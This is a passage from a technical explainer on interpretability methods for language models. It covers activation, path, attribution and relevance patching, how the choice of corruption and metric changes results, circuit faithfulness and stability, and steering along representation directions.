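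Denoising can therefore succeed with a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that all the relevant information passes through. To test a complete circuit, researchers instead noise everything outside it at once and check how much of the behaviour survives. Usually only some of it does, and how good that result is depends on the size of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80 per cent of performance with 1 per cent of the components than 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

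### Choosing what to patch

The broadest common patch replaces the whole residual stream at one layer and token position, including everything that earlier layers have written there. This patch is almost certain to work near the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) notes that the model computes its logits from the final state of the stream. Replacing that state at the answer position with the clean one gives exactly the clean logits, so the normalised effect is 1 for any behaviour and any pair of prompts. If we patch one layer earlier, the remaining attention heads can still bring in information from the corrupted prompt, but they have little opportunity to change the result. Success near the last layer therefore shows that the answer has reached that position by that layer, but not where the model computed it.

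Patching the embeddings can be just as uninformative, because if the prompts differ only in the landmark, replacing the landmark's embeddings turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. The informative results come from the cases in between. Suppose patching the stream at the landmark works only up to layer 15, and patching it at the final "in" starts to work at around the same layer. Then information about the landmark has probably moved from the first position to the second near layer 15.

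Patching an attention head's output is narrower than patching the residual stream, since it replaces only what that head adds to the stream. Researchers can also patch only the head's queries, keys or values. In an MLP, they can patch the output at one position or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and working down to smaller parts. The saved activations can also come from another model, such as a fine-tuned version of the one being patched.

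### Path patching

Patching a component changes the input of everything that reads from it, which can hide how components are connected. For example, component A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens that effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching whole components can't distinguish these two cases. Path patching can, because it changes only what one component receives from another.

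Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised it to any set of paths. They explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Ordinarily all four copies are equal, but researchers can set each one separately. Let f₀ double its input and f₁ triple its input. With x = 1, f₀ outputs 2, f₁ outputs 3 × (2 + 1) = 9, and y is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. With x = 2, f₀ would output 4. Putting that 4 into the original run has a different effect for each route:

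| Where the new output of f₀ goes | Result | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 15 + 4 + 1 = 20 | +8 |
| Only to f₁ | 15 + 2 + 1 = 18 | +6 |
| Only to the final sum | 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 | +2 |

The changes of 6 and 2 add up to 8 because both layers are linear. In a real transformer they need not add up.

To test a path between two heads, Wang and colleagues first save activations on an original prompt and an altered one. They then rerun the original prompt, replacing the earlier head's output with its output on the altered prompt. In this run, they hold every other head at its original value but let MLPs recompute, so the path can run through an MLP but not through a third head. They save what the later head would have computed and patch only that result into a final run on the original prompt.

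Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the account of induction heads from Elhage and colleagues. In the simplest version of that account, an induction head's query and value depend only on the token at their own position, and its key depends only on a head that attends to the previous token. The team noised every other path into the induction heads of a two-layer model without MLPs and measured how much the prediction loss changed on each token. On their scale, 100 per cent means that the loss did not change on any token, and 0 per cent means that it changed as much as it would if the induction heads were ignored altogether.

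The simple account scored 28.2 per cent, so it describes a real part of what these heads do but leaves out most of their effect. Other first-layer heads also attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of its token. Adding those paths raised the score to 48.6 per cent. Letting the heads match the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2 per cent. The researchers then looked at words where the patched model did worse than the original, and noticed that many were names that had appeared earlier in the text. One of the induction heads was apparently also copying words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Adding the paths for this copying raised the score to 73.5 per cent.

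Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a set of paths is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set that contains a majority gets a perfect score, because its members always produce the same output and outnumber the rest. The test would class the other components as unimportant, even though they also contribute to the vote.

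### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes impractical for small components in large models. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects together from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient of the output score with respect to every activation, meaning how fast the score changes as that activation changes. The estimate for a component with activation n is

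estimated effect = (n_patch − n_original) · ∂M/∂n,

where M is the score, such as the logit difference, and the gradient comes from the original run. This assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the old activation to the new one. If M = n² and the patch changes n from 3 to 5, the gradient at 3 is 6 and the estimate is 2 × 6 = 12. The true change is 25 − 9 = 16.

The approximation can still be useful. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to the connections between components and removed those with the lowest estimates. On average across the tasks tested, this recovered known circuits better than existing automated methods, including those that used real patching.

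Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the score for one is 8 higher than for the other. The higher-scoring position receives a weight of 0.9997, and the softmax is almost flat there, so small changes in the score barely change the weight. If a patch lowers that score by 10, the weight falls to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003. The researchers fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the computation after them.

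The other problem arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10 per cent, at −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. To disrupt such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They recommend using the estimates to rank components and then actually patching the highest-ranked ones. This catches false positives but not components that the ranking missed.

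### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduce relevance patching, which keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that divides a network's output among its parts by working backwards through the layers. To compute these coefficients, the method treats some nonlinear steps as fixed multiplications. In layer normalisation, for example, it keeps the divisor at its value from the original run. An MLP's activation function multiplies each input by a factor that depends on that input, and RelP holds this factor constant too. The method still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

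The comparison used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives an object, with the two people's names swapped between the prompts in each pair. Each method's score is the correlation between its estimates and the results of real activation patching. In the table, the first number in each cell is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP.

| What was patched | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
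|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753, 0.968 | 0.740, 0.853 | 0.391, 0.769 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.395, 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.471, 0.622 |

For the MLPs of GPT-2 large, attribution patching was no better than guessing, while RelP came close to the results of activation patching. RelP was more accurate in every comparison across eight models except for attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where both methods were accurate. It was least accurate for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, although researchers most need approximations for large models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues caution that users have to choose suitable rules for each architecture, and that their own tests covered only tasks with a single-token answer and a known alternative prompt.

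Another option is to correct the gradient estimate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. They estimate this error from the curvature of the score, or how fast the gradient changes. In the example with M = n², the curvature is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which turns the estimate of 12 into the true 16. Real networks are not quadratic, so some error remains. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B.

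The size of the correction also indicates when to distrust the original estimate. Zhang and Wang divide the correction by the original estimate to get a reliability score, which is 4/12, or about 0.33, in this example. When the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. Researchers can then limit the more compute-intensive correction, or a real patch, to the components with high scores.

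## How the choice of corruption and metric changes the result

Researchers judge attribution patching by how closely it matches activation patching, but activation patching can also give different answers about the same model and behaviour. The results can depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt, how they score the output and how many activations they replace at once. Zhang and Nanda varied these choices and compared the results, mainly using published accounts of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts and how GPT-2 small works out who received an object.

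### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a model with 1.5 billion parameters retrieves facts, such as the city that contains the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, uses the three runs of activation patching but needs no second prompt. In the corrupted run, they keep the same prompt and add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. They then restore clean activations and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

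Across 1,000 facts that the model predicted correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt necessarily had strong effects too, but the researchers had not expected such a strong effect as early as layer 15.

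Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately to compare their effects. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs then recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. In another test, they restored the stream at that token while holding its MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before, so the MLPs in between seemed essential. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes its last token, and then edited facts by changing MLP weights in those layers.

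The researchers found the same pattern with uniform noise and with noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings, although the effects were smaller. Noise of only one standard deviation barely changed the answer, so there was too little change to reverse. But all of these tests used random noise rather than replacing the subject with another real one.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

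The other test bed comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the other one in 99.3 per cent of such prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Working backwards from the logits, Wang and colleagues found that their 26-head circuit works roughly as follows:

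1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads supply a similar signal by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the end of the prompt. There it changes the queries of the name mover heads, so that they attend less to "John".
3. The name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

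The circuit also contains two negative name mover heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to and so make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. Disabling all three ordinary name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because the circuit has eight backup name movers.

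When the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation, the logit difference was still 87 per cent of the full model's. They then tested whether the circuit was complete by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, which should respond alike if nothing is missing. The two did respond alike when the heads were chosen at random, but an automated search found sets of heads for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart. The circuit is therefore incomplete, but researchers can still compare other methods against its list of heads with known roles.

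### Noise or a similar token

The alternative to noise is to swap the key tokens for similar ones, as in the Colosseum example. Zhang and Nanda call this symmetric token replacement. To compare it with noise on factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49 per cent.

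They then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, they reproduced the earlier result, a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared when they swapped tokens instead. They repeated the comparison with other window sizes, and the peak was always two to five times higher with noise.

However, noise doesn't always exaggerate a peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping tokens gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Researchers therefore can't correct a noise-based result just by scaling it down.

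For the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" by adding noise to it or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They patched each of the 144 heads in turn and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

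| Corruption | Score | Heads that seem to help | Heads that seem to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped token | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swapped token | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swapped token | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
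| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Every head in the table belongs to the published circuit, but no combination found more than eight of the circuit's 26 heads. The most suspicious result is for head 0.10, a duplicate token head that should help the model but seems to harm it under noise. On clean prompts it attends from the second "John" to the first, and under noise this attention largely vanishes. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly.

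The name movers also behaved abnormally under noise. On clean prompts they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. After a token swap they attended just as selectively, but to the other name, which was now the right answer. After noise they split their attention almost evenly, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers' attention. On the normalised scale, where 1 is the clean result, this brought the logit difference to 1.04 after a token swap but only 0.49 after noise. A researcher using noise could therefore underrate the S-inhibition heads because the noise had also disrupted the name movers.

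Zhang and Nanda regard this as tentative evidence that noise pushes the model off-distribution, but they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. Part of the gap on factual recall may have another cause. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both landmarks, so swapping one for the other preserves whatever the model computes about landmarks in general, which noise can also destroy. An MLP that helps the model recognise a landmark could therefore matter under noise but not after a swap, and both results could be correct.

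This explanation works less well for a task that requires the model to complete a year. Given "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 45. Replacing "45" with "01" identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, which earlier studies had already found to be important using more elaborate methods. Adding noise instead identified a largely different set. With noise, head 6.1 also looked harmful when scored by logit difference but helpful when scored by probability.

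### Which token to corrupt

The name mover heads produce the answer, but the table includes only one of the three, head 9.9. Zhang and Nanda found the other two, 9.6 and 10.0, by corrupting different tokens. They replaced "Mary" and the first "John" with random names and left the second "John" unchanged. With logit difference as the metric, patching then detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but it no longer detected any S-inhibition heads.

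The two corruptions remove different information. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" keeps both names in their original places and changes only which one is repeated, so patching mainly finds heads that handle the repetition. Replacing the first two names removes "Mary" from the prompt. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then can't help, because the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. Restoring a name mover's output does help, because it puts "Mary" back directly.

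### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

After a token swap, the probability metric did not detect head 11.10, one of the negative name movers. In the corrupted run, the model gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head can lower this to zero at most, an effect of −0.03. The average effect across all heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a harmful head had to reach −0.027, two standard deviations below the average, to count as detected. That would mean removing nearly all of the remaining probability, and head 11.10 reached only −0.022.

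Because of the softmax function, the same change in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. Suppose a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 and leaves every other logit unchanged. If "Mary" starts with a probability of 0.5, it falls to 0.27, a change of 0.23. If it starts at 0.03, it falls to 0.011, a change of 0.019. The head's effect on probability is 12 times smaller in the second case, even though the logit difference between "Mary" and any other token falls by 1 in both.

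Under noise, "Mary" kept a probability of 0.13, which could still fall far enough for the probability metric to detect head 11.10. Zhang and Nanda also tested replacing all the names with unrelated ones, which reduced the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. The probability metric then detected neither negative name mover, while logit difference still detected both.

The choice of metric also affects which tokens appear important for factual recall. Zhang and Nanda totaled the effects of patching MLPs at the subject's last token and divided by the total for its middle tokens. With a token swap, the ratio was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when noise was combined with logit difference. Some of the evidence that the last token is special therefore depends on using probability as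 the metric.

Another advantage of logit difference is that it ignores changes common to both answers. If a head raises the logits of all names by 2, the probability of "Mary" may rise because other words become less likely, but the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" stays the same. Such a head helps the model produce a name but not choose the right one. Whether to ignore it depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

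KL divergence compares whole probability distributions. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the clean run's probability divided by the other run's, then averages these logarithms using the clean run's probabilities as weights. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A patch's effect is how much it reduces the divergence from the clean run. This can reveal changes to tokens the researcher didn't think to check, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task. Zhang and Nanda consider KL divergence a reasonable choice for finding circuits. In their tests, it detected both negative name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but neither when they corrupted the first two names. Logit difference detected both with either corruption.

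### Patching several layers together

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers at a time because restoring single layers had so little effect. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching several neighbouring MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of patching each one separately. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, the peak effect of the joint patch was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. With other combinations of corruption and metric, the joint peak was typically at least 20 per cent higher than the sum.

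Restoring a window of layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone, for two possible reasons. When a researcher restores only layer 15, the MLP in layer 16 still receives a largely corrupted stream and adds a corrupted output to it. Restoring a window that covers both layers overwrites that output too. The layers may also have a joint effect that none has alone. For example, if a later component needs clean input from two layers, restoring only one of them does nothing, so the separate effects add up to 0 however large the joint effect is.

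A peak from a ten-layer window therefore reflects the joint effect of all ten layers, and a researcher can't attribute it to the middle layer. When patching single layers, Zhang and Nanda found at most a weak peak in the middle of GPT-2 XL. This is compatible with facts being spread over many MLPs, which Meng and colleagues thought likely, but it makes the location less precise than their plots suggest.

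### What Zhang and Nanda recommend

"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" recommends corrupting prompts by swapping in similar tokens, and using noise only when no similar token of the right length exists. It prefers logit difference as the metric and advises against probability, which can hide components that hurt the model's performance. It suggests patching single layers first and trying windows of several layers only if the single-layer effects are small. When a prompt has several key tokens, it recommends corrupting different ones in separate experiments.

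The experiments covered only denoising and models with at most 6 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to noising or larger models. The detection rule is also somewhat arbitrary. With a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations instead of two, the probability metric would have detected head 11.10.

### Scoring a whole circuit

Similar choices arise when researchers test a finished circuit by disabling everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six, including which values replace the disabled activations and whether to disable whole components or single connections. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same set of choices.

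Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87 per cent for faithfulness, measured here as the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. The score rose substantially when they disabled connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced activations with those from a single altered prompt instead of an average over many, and when they disabled heads at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0 or above 100 per cent. The version they consider closest to the original hypothesis about the circuit had a median score well above 100 per cent.

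The result also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before calculating a percentage or calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 divided by 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, while Miller and colleagues calculated percentages first and got substantially higher scores. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average but does much better or worse on many individual prompts.

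Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit is correct or incorrect only relative to a specified test. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, but setting it to zero removes the position information and breaks the model. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only if the test sets activations to zero. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automated methods failed to recover this circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

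One response is to fix the choices so that researchers can at least compare methods fairly. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with set pairs of original and altered prompts for four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Its language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-2 small answers 92 per cent of the indirect-object prompts correctly but no more than 10 per cent in any other task, so researchers can't test their methods on it alone.

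The benchmark uses logit difference, citing Zhang and Nanda. If m is that score, the faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(everything disabled)) / (m(full model) − m(everything disabled)).

Mueller and colleagues calculate faithfulness, f, for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it against size. They take two measures from the curve because researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes. The area under the curve is larger when circuits perform the task well. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is larger when circuits differ more from the full model, whether they do better or worse.

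Leaving the negative name movers out of a circuit could raise f above 1, which improves the area under the curve but worsens the distance measure. If f were 1.3 over half the range of sizes and 0.7 over the other half, the area under the curve would be 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size, but the distance measure would be 0.3 instead of 0. A researcher who wants to know why a model behaves badly usually needs the distance measure, because components that work against the behaviour are part of the explanation.

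### How stable the results are

Even when the method is fixed, patching results depend on the choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exact patching effects for every connection in GPT-2 small on indirect-object prompts. A connection's effect varied greatly between prompts, although the prompts came from the same templates.

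A connection's average effect can be reliable even if the effect varies between prompts. If the standard deviation between prompts is 0.3, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.03. The circuit can be less reliable than these averages when researchers build it by keeping only the connections whose average effect is above a cut-off. A small change in an average can then add or remove a connection, and many connections may be close to the cut-off.

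Méloux and colleagues measured how stable circuits are by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searching for a circuit in each. They compared two circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections with 80 in common would score 80/120, or 0.67. They also reworded prompts, changed the corruption and varied the search settings. They tested Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks, and the circuits changed considerably under almost all of these variations. The searches used fast approximations like attribution patching, which add their own errors. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely bootstrap their results and report how stable they are.

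Checking stability can also help find better circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches were particularly effective in a competition based on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. One combined the results of several methods, and the other filtered out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Practice in 2026

Scores that compare only two answers, such as logit difference, can mislead when a patch makes both answers very unlikely, and some recent studies guard against this. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that the probability of "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.001 and that of "cat" falls from 0.05 to 0.002. "Cat" is now more likely than "dog", so the patch seems to have switched the answer, although the model will almost certainly output neither.

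*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studies how models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", by patching the residual stream at the last token. It counts a patch as switching the answer only if the two possible answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30. Under this requirement, a control patch using a random vector of matching size switched the answer about 2 per cent of the time. The paper also reports how far each patch moved the logit difference, which separates a slight change of preference from a complete one.

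The thresholds were set before the full experiment, which covered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and prompts in six languages. In 17 of the 18 model-language combinations, a middle layer carried whether the condition was true, separately from the answer word. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, scored 0.57 on a test that required 0.6. It would have passed at another layer, but it was still reported as a failure under the original rule.

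Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested much larger models than Zhang and Nanda did. They studied rhyming couplets in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, up to 70 billion parameters. After a first line ending in "fright", they replaced the activation at the line break with one from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then took the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same patch had almost no effect at any layer, although patching the rhyme word itself worked well. Yet probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in all three models.

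Ma and Rui give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent for the Gemma result. The 100 completions came from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. They calculated the interval by resampling whole pairs. Treating the completions as independent would have given a much narrower interval, about 54 to 72 per cent. With only five pairs, even the wider interval is a rough estimate.

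Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect. When the heads were ranked by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word, patching the top three together did almost nothing, but patching the top five together produced the new rhyme 46 per cent of the time. The usual procedure of patching one head at a time would have missed all five.

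## How representations are edited along a direction

Activation patching usually replaces an entire activation, so a successful patch doesn't show which part of the content mattered. For example, at the end of a film review, the residual stream might hold the review's sentiment, language and subject. Representation editing changes the activation only along one direction or within a small subspace.

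This approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If sentiment has such a direction, moving an activation along it towards positive sentiment should affect later layers much as a more positive text would. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that the hypothesis is stronger than what researchers usually test. Any smooth function is roughly linear over a small enough range, so small edits on familiar prompts could work even if no single direction represented the concept everywhere.

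Two papers from 2023 shaped the current methods. Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They run a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtract one activation from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it processes a different text. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues described a broader programme of studying concepts such as honesty and power-seeking in a model's activations. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides this work into reading, which locates a concept, and control, which uses it to change the output.

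### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set at the same layer and a matching token position, and subtract one average from the other. If the activations average (4, 3) for positive reviews and (1, −1) for negative ones, the direction is r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector r̂ is (0.6, 0.8).

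Averaging removes most of what varies within both sets, such as the films' titles, but keeps everything that differs systematically between them. If the positive reviews were also longer, r would partly represent length. Using a single pair of prompts, as in the original form of activation addition, removes much less of the variation. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how many pairs are enough, using 36 datasets about a chat model's behaviour. For most datasets, a direction computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular). Braun drew the smaller samples from the same 500 pairs, so the agreement looks slightly better than it would with fresh data.

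A trained linear probe also gives a direction, because its weights form a vector. But the probe is trained to separate the two sets, and the direction that separates them best also depends on how the activations vary around their averages. Suppose that within each set the first coordinate has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 16, and the two are uncorrelated. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, divides each coordinate of r by its variance, which gives (3/1, 4/16) = (3, 0.25). The two averages are 3.2 standard deviations apart along this direction and only 1.5 along r. The classifier separates the sets better by giving the second coordinate little weight, but if later layers use that coordinate, an edit along (3, 0.25) will leave most of what they use unchanged.

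Difference-in-means and probes sometimes find nearly the same direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) computed both directions from the adjectives in simple film reviews, and their cosine similarity in the first layer of GPT-2 small was 0.99. However, on the 500 concepts in the *AxBench* benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the two methods were equally good at detecting concepts in text, but difference-in-means was more than twice as good at steering the model towards them.

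*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports another case in which a direction that may be good enough for monitoring a model fails to steer it as intended. It found both a general truth direction and domain-specific ones. Steering with most of the domain-specific directions made the model more truthful, but steering with the general one made it less truthful.

### Adding, removing and replacing a component

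Suppose a review gives the activation h = (5, 0). Its component along r̂ is the dot product r̂ᵀh = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Researchers can edit that component in several ways:

| Edit | Formula | Edited activation | New component along r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + r | (8, 4) | 8 |
| Directional ablation | h − r̂(r̂ᵀh) | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Replacement by the average, 2.3 | h − r̂(r̂ᵀh) + 2.3r̂ | (4.58, −0.56) | 2.3 |
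| Swap with h′ = (−2, −1) | h − r̂(r̂ᵀh) + r̂(r̂ᵀh′) | (2, −4) | −2 |

Every edit in the table leaves the part of h perpendicular to r̂ unchanged.

Addition tests whether a direction can produce a behaviour. Researchers multiply r by a chosen strength and add the result to every activation. Tigges and colleagues had a model continue a glowing film review while they added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent. Even so, this direction may not be the one the model itself uses, as the earlier toy model illustrates.

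Directional ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a given direction. Tigges and colleagues selected real film reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, then removed a sentiment direction from the model's activations at every token position and layer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If accuracy had not fallen, the model might still have been using sentiment information stored along other directions.

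Removing the sentiment direction only at commas, which have no sentiment of their own, also reduced accuracy, to 82 per cent. Replacing the commas' whole activations with the average comma activation instead reduced it to 81 per cent. The similar results suggest most of what the commas contributed to this task lay along the sentiment direction. The model had apparently gathered the sentiment of nearby phrases at the commas.

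Directional ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero, but zero isn't necessarily neutral. In the example, the average activation has a component of 4.8 for positive reviews and −0.2 for negative ones, so setting it to zero makes every review look almost like an average negative one along r̂. Setting it to 2.3, the midpoint of the two averages, also removes the differences between reviews along r̂, without pushing them all towards one side. If a model starts calling every review negative after directional ablation, the researcher should check whether the cause is the missing information or the choice of zero.

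Swapping tests whether the component carries a particular value. In the table, h′ might come from a negative review, and its component of −2 replaces the 3 in h. If the component carries sentiment, the model should now treat the first review as negative but otherwise unchanged. This is activation patching restricted to one direction, and comparing it with an ordinary patch shows how much of the ordinary patch's effect the direction misses. In the circuit that Tigges and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small, swapping only the sentiment component at the emotive words reversed 58 per cent of the model's answers, while swapping the full activations at the same positions reversed 97 per cent.

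### Distributed alignment search

Difference-in-means and probes choose a direction before anyone tests its effect on the model. Distributed alignment search instead learns which direction or subspace to swap. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), extending their earlier work on interchange interventions. For sentiment, it works as follows:

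1. Researchers choose a variable they think the model uses, here whether a review is positive, and work out what the model should answer if that variable took its value from another review.
2. They rotate the activations from both reviews into a new set of coordinates. They replace a chosen number of coordinates in the first activation with those from the second, rotate the result back, and run the rest of the model.
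3. They compare the answer with the prediction and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation. The model's own weights stay fixed.

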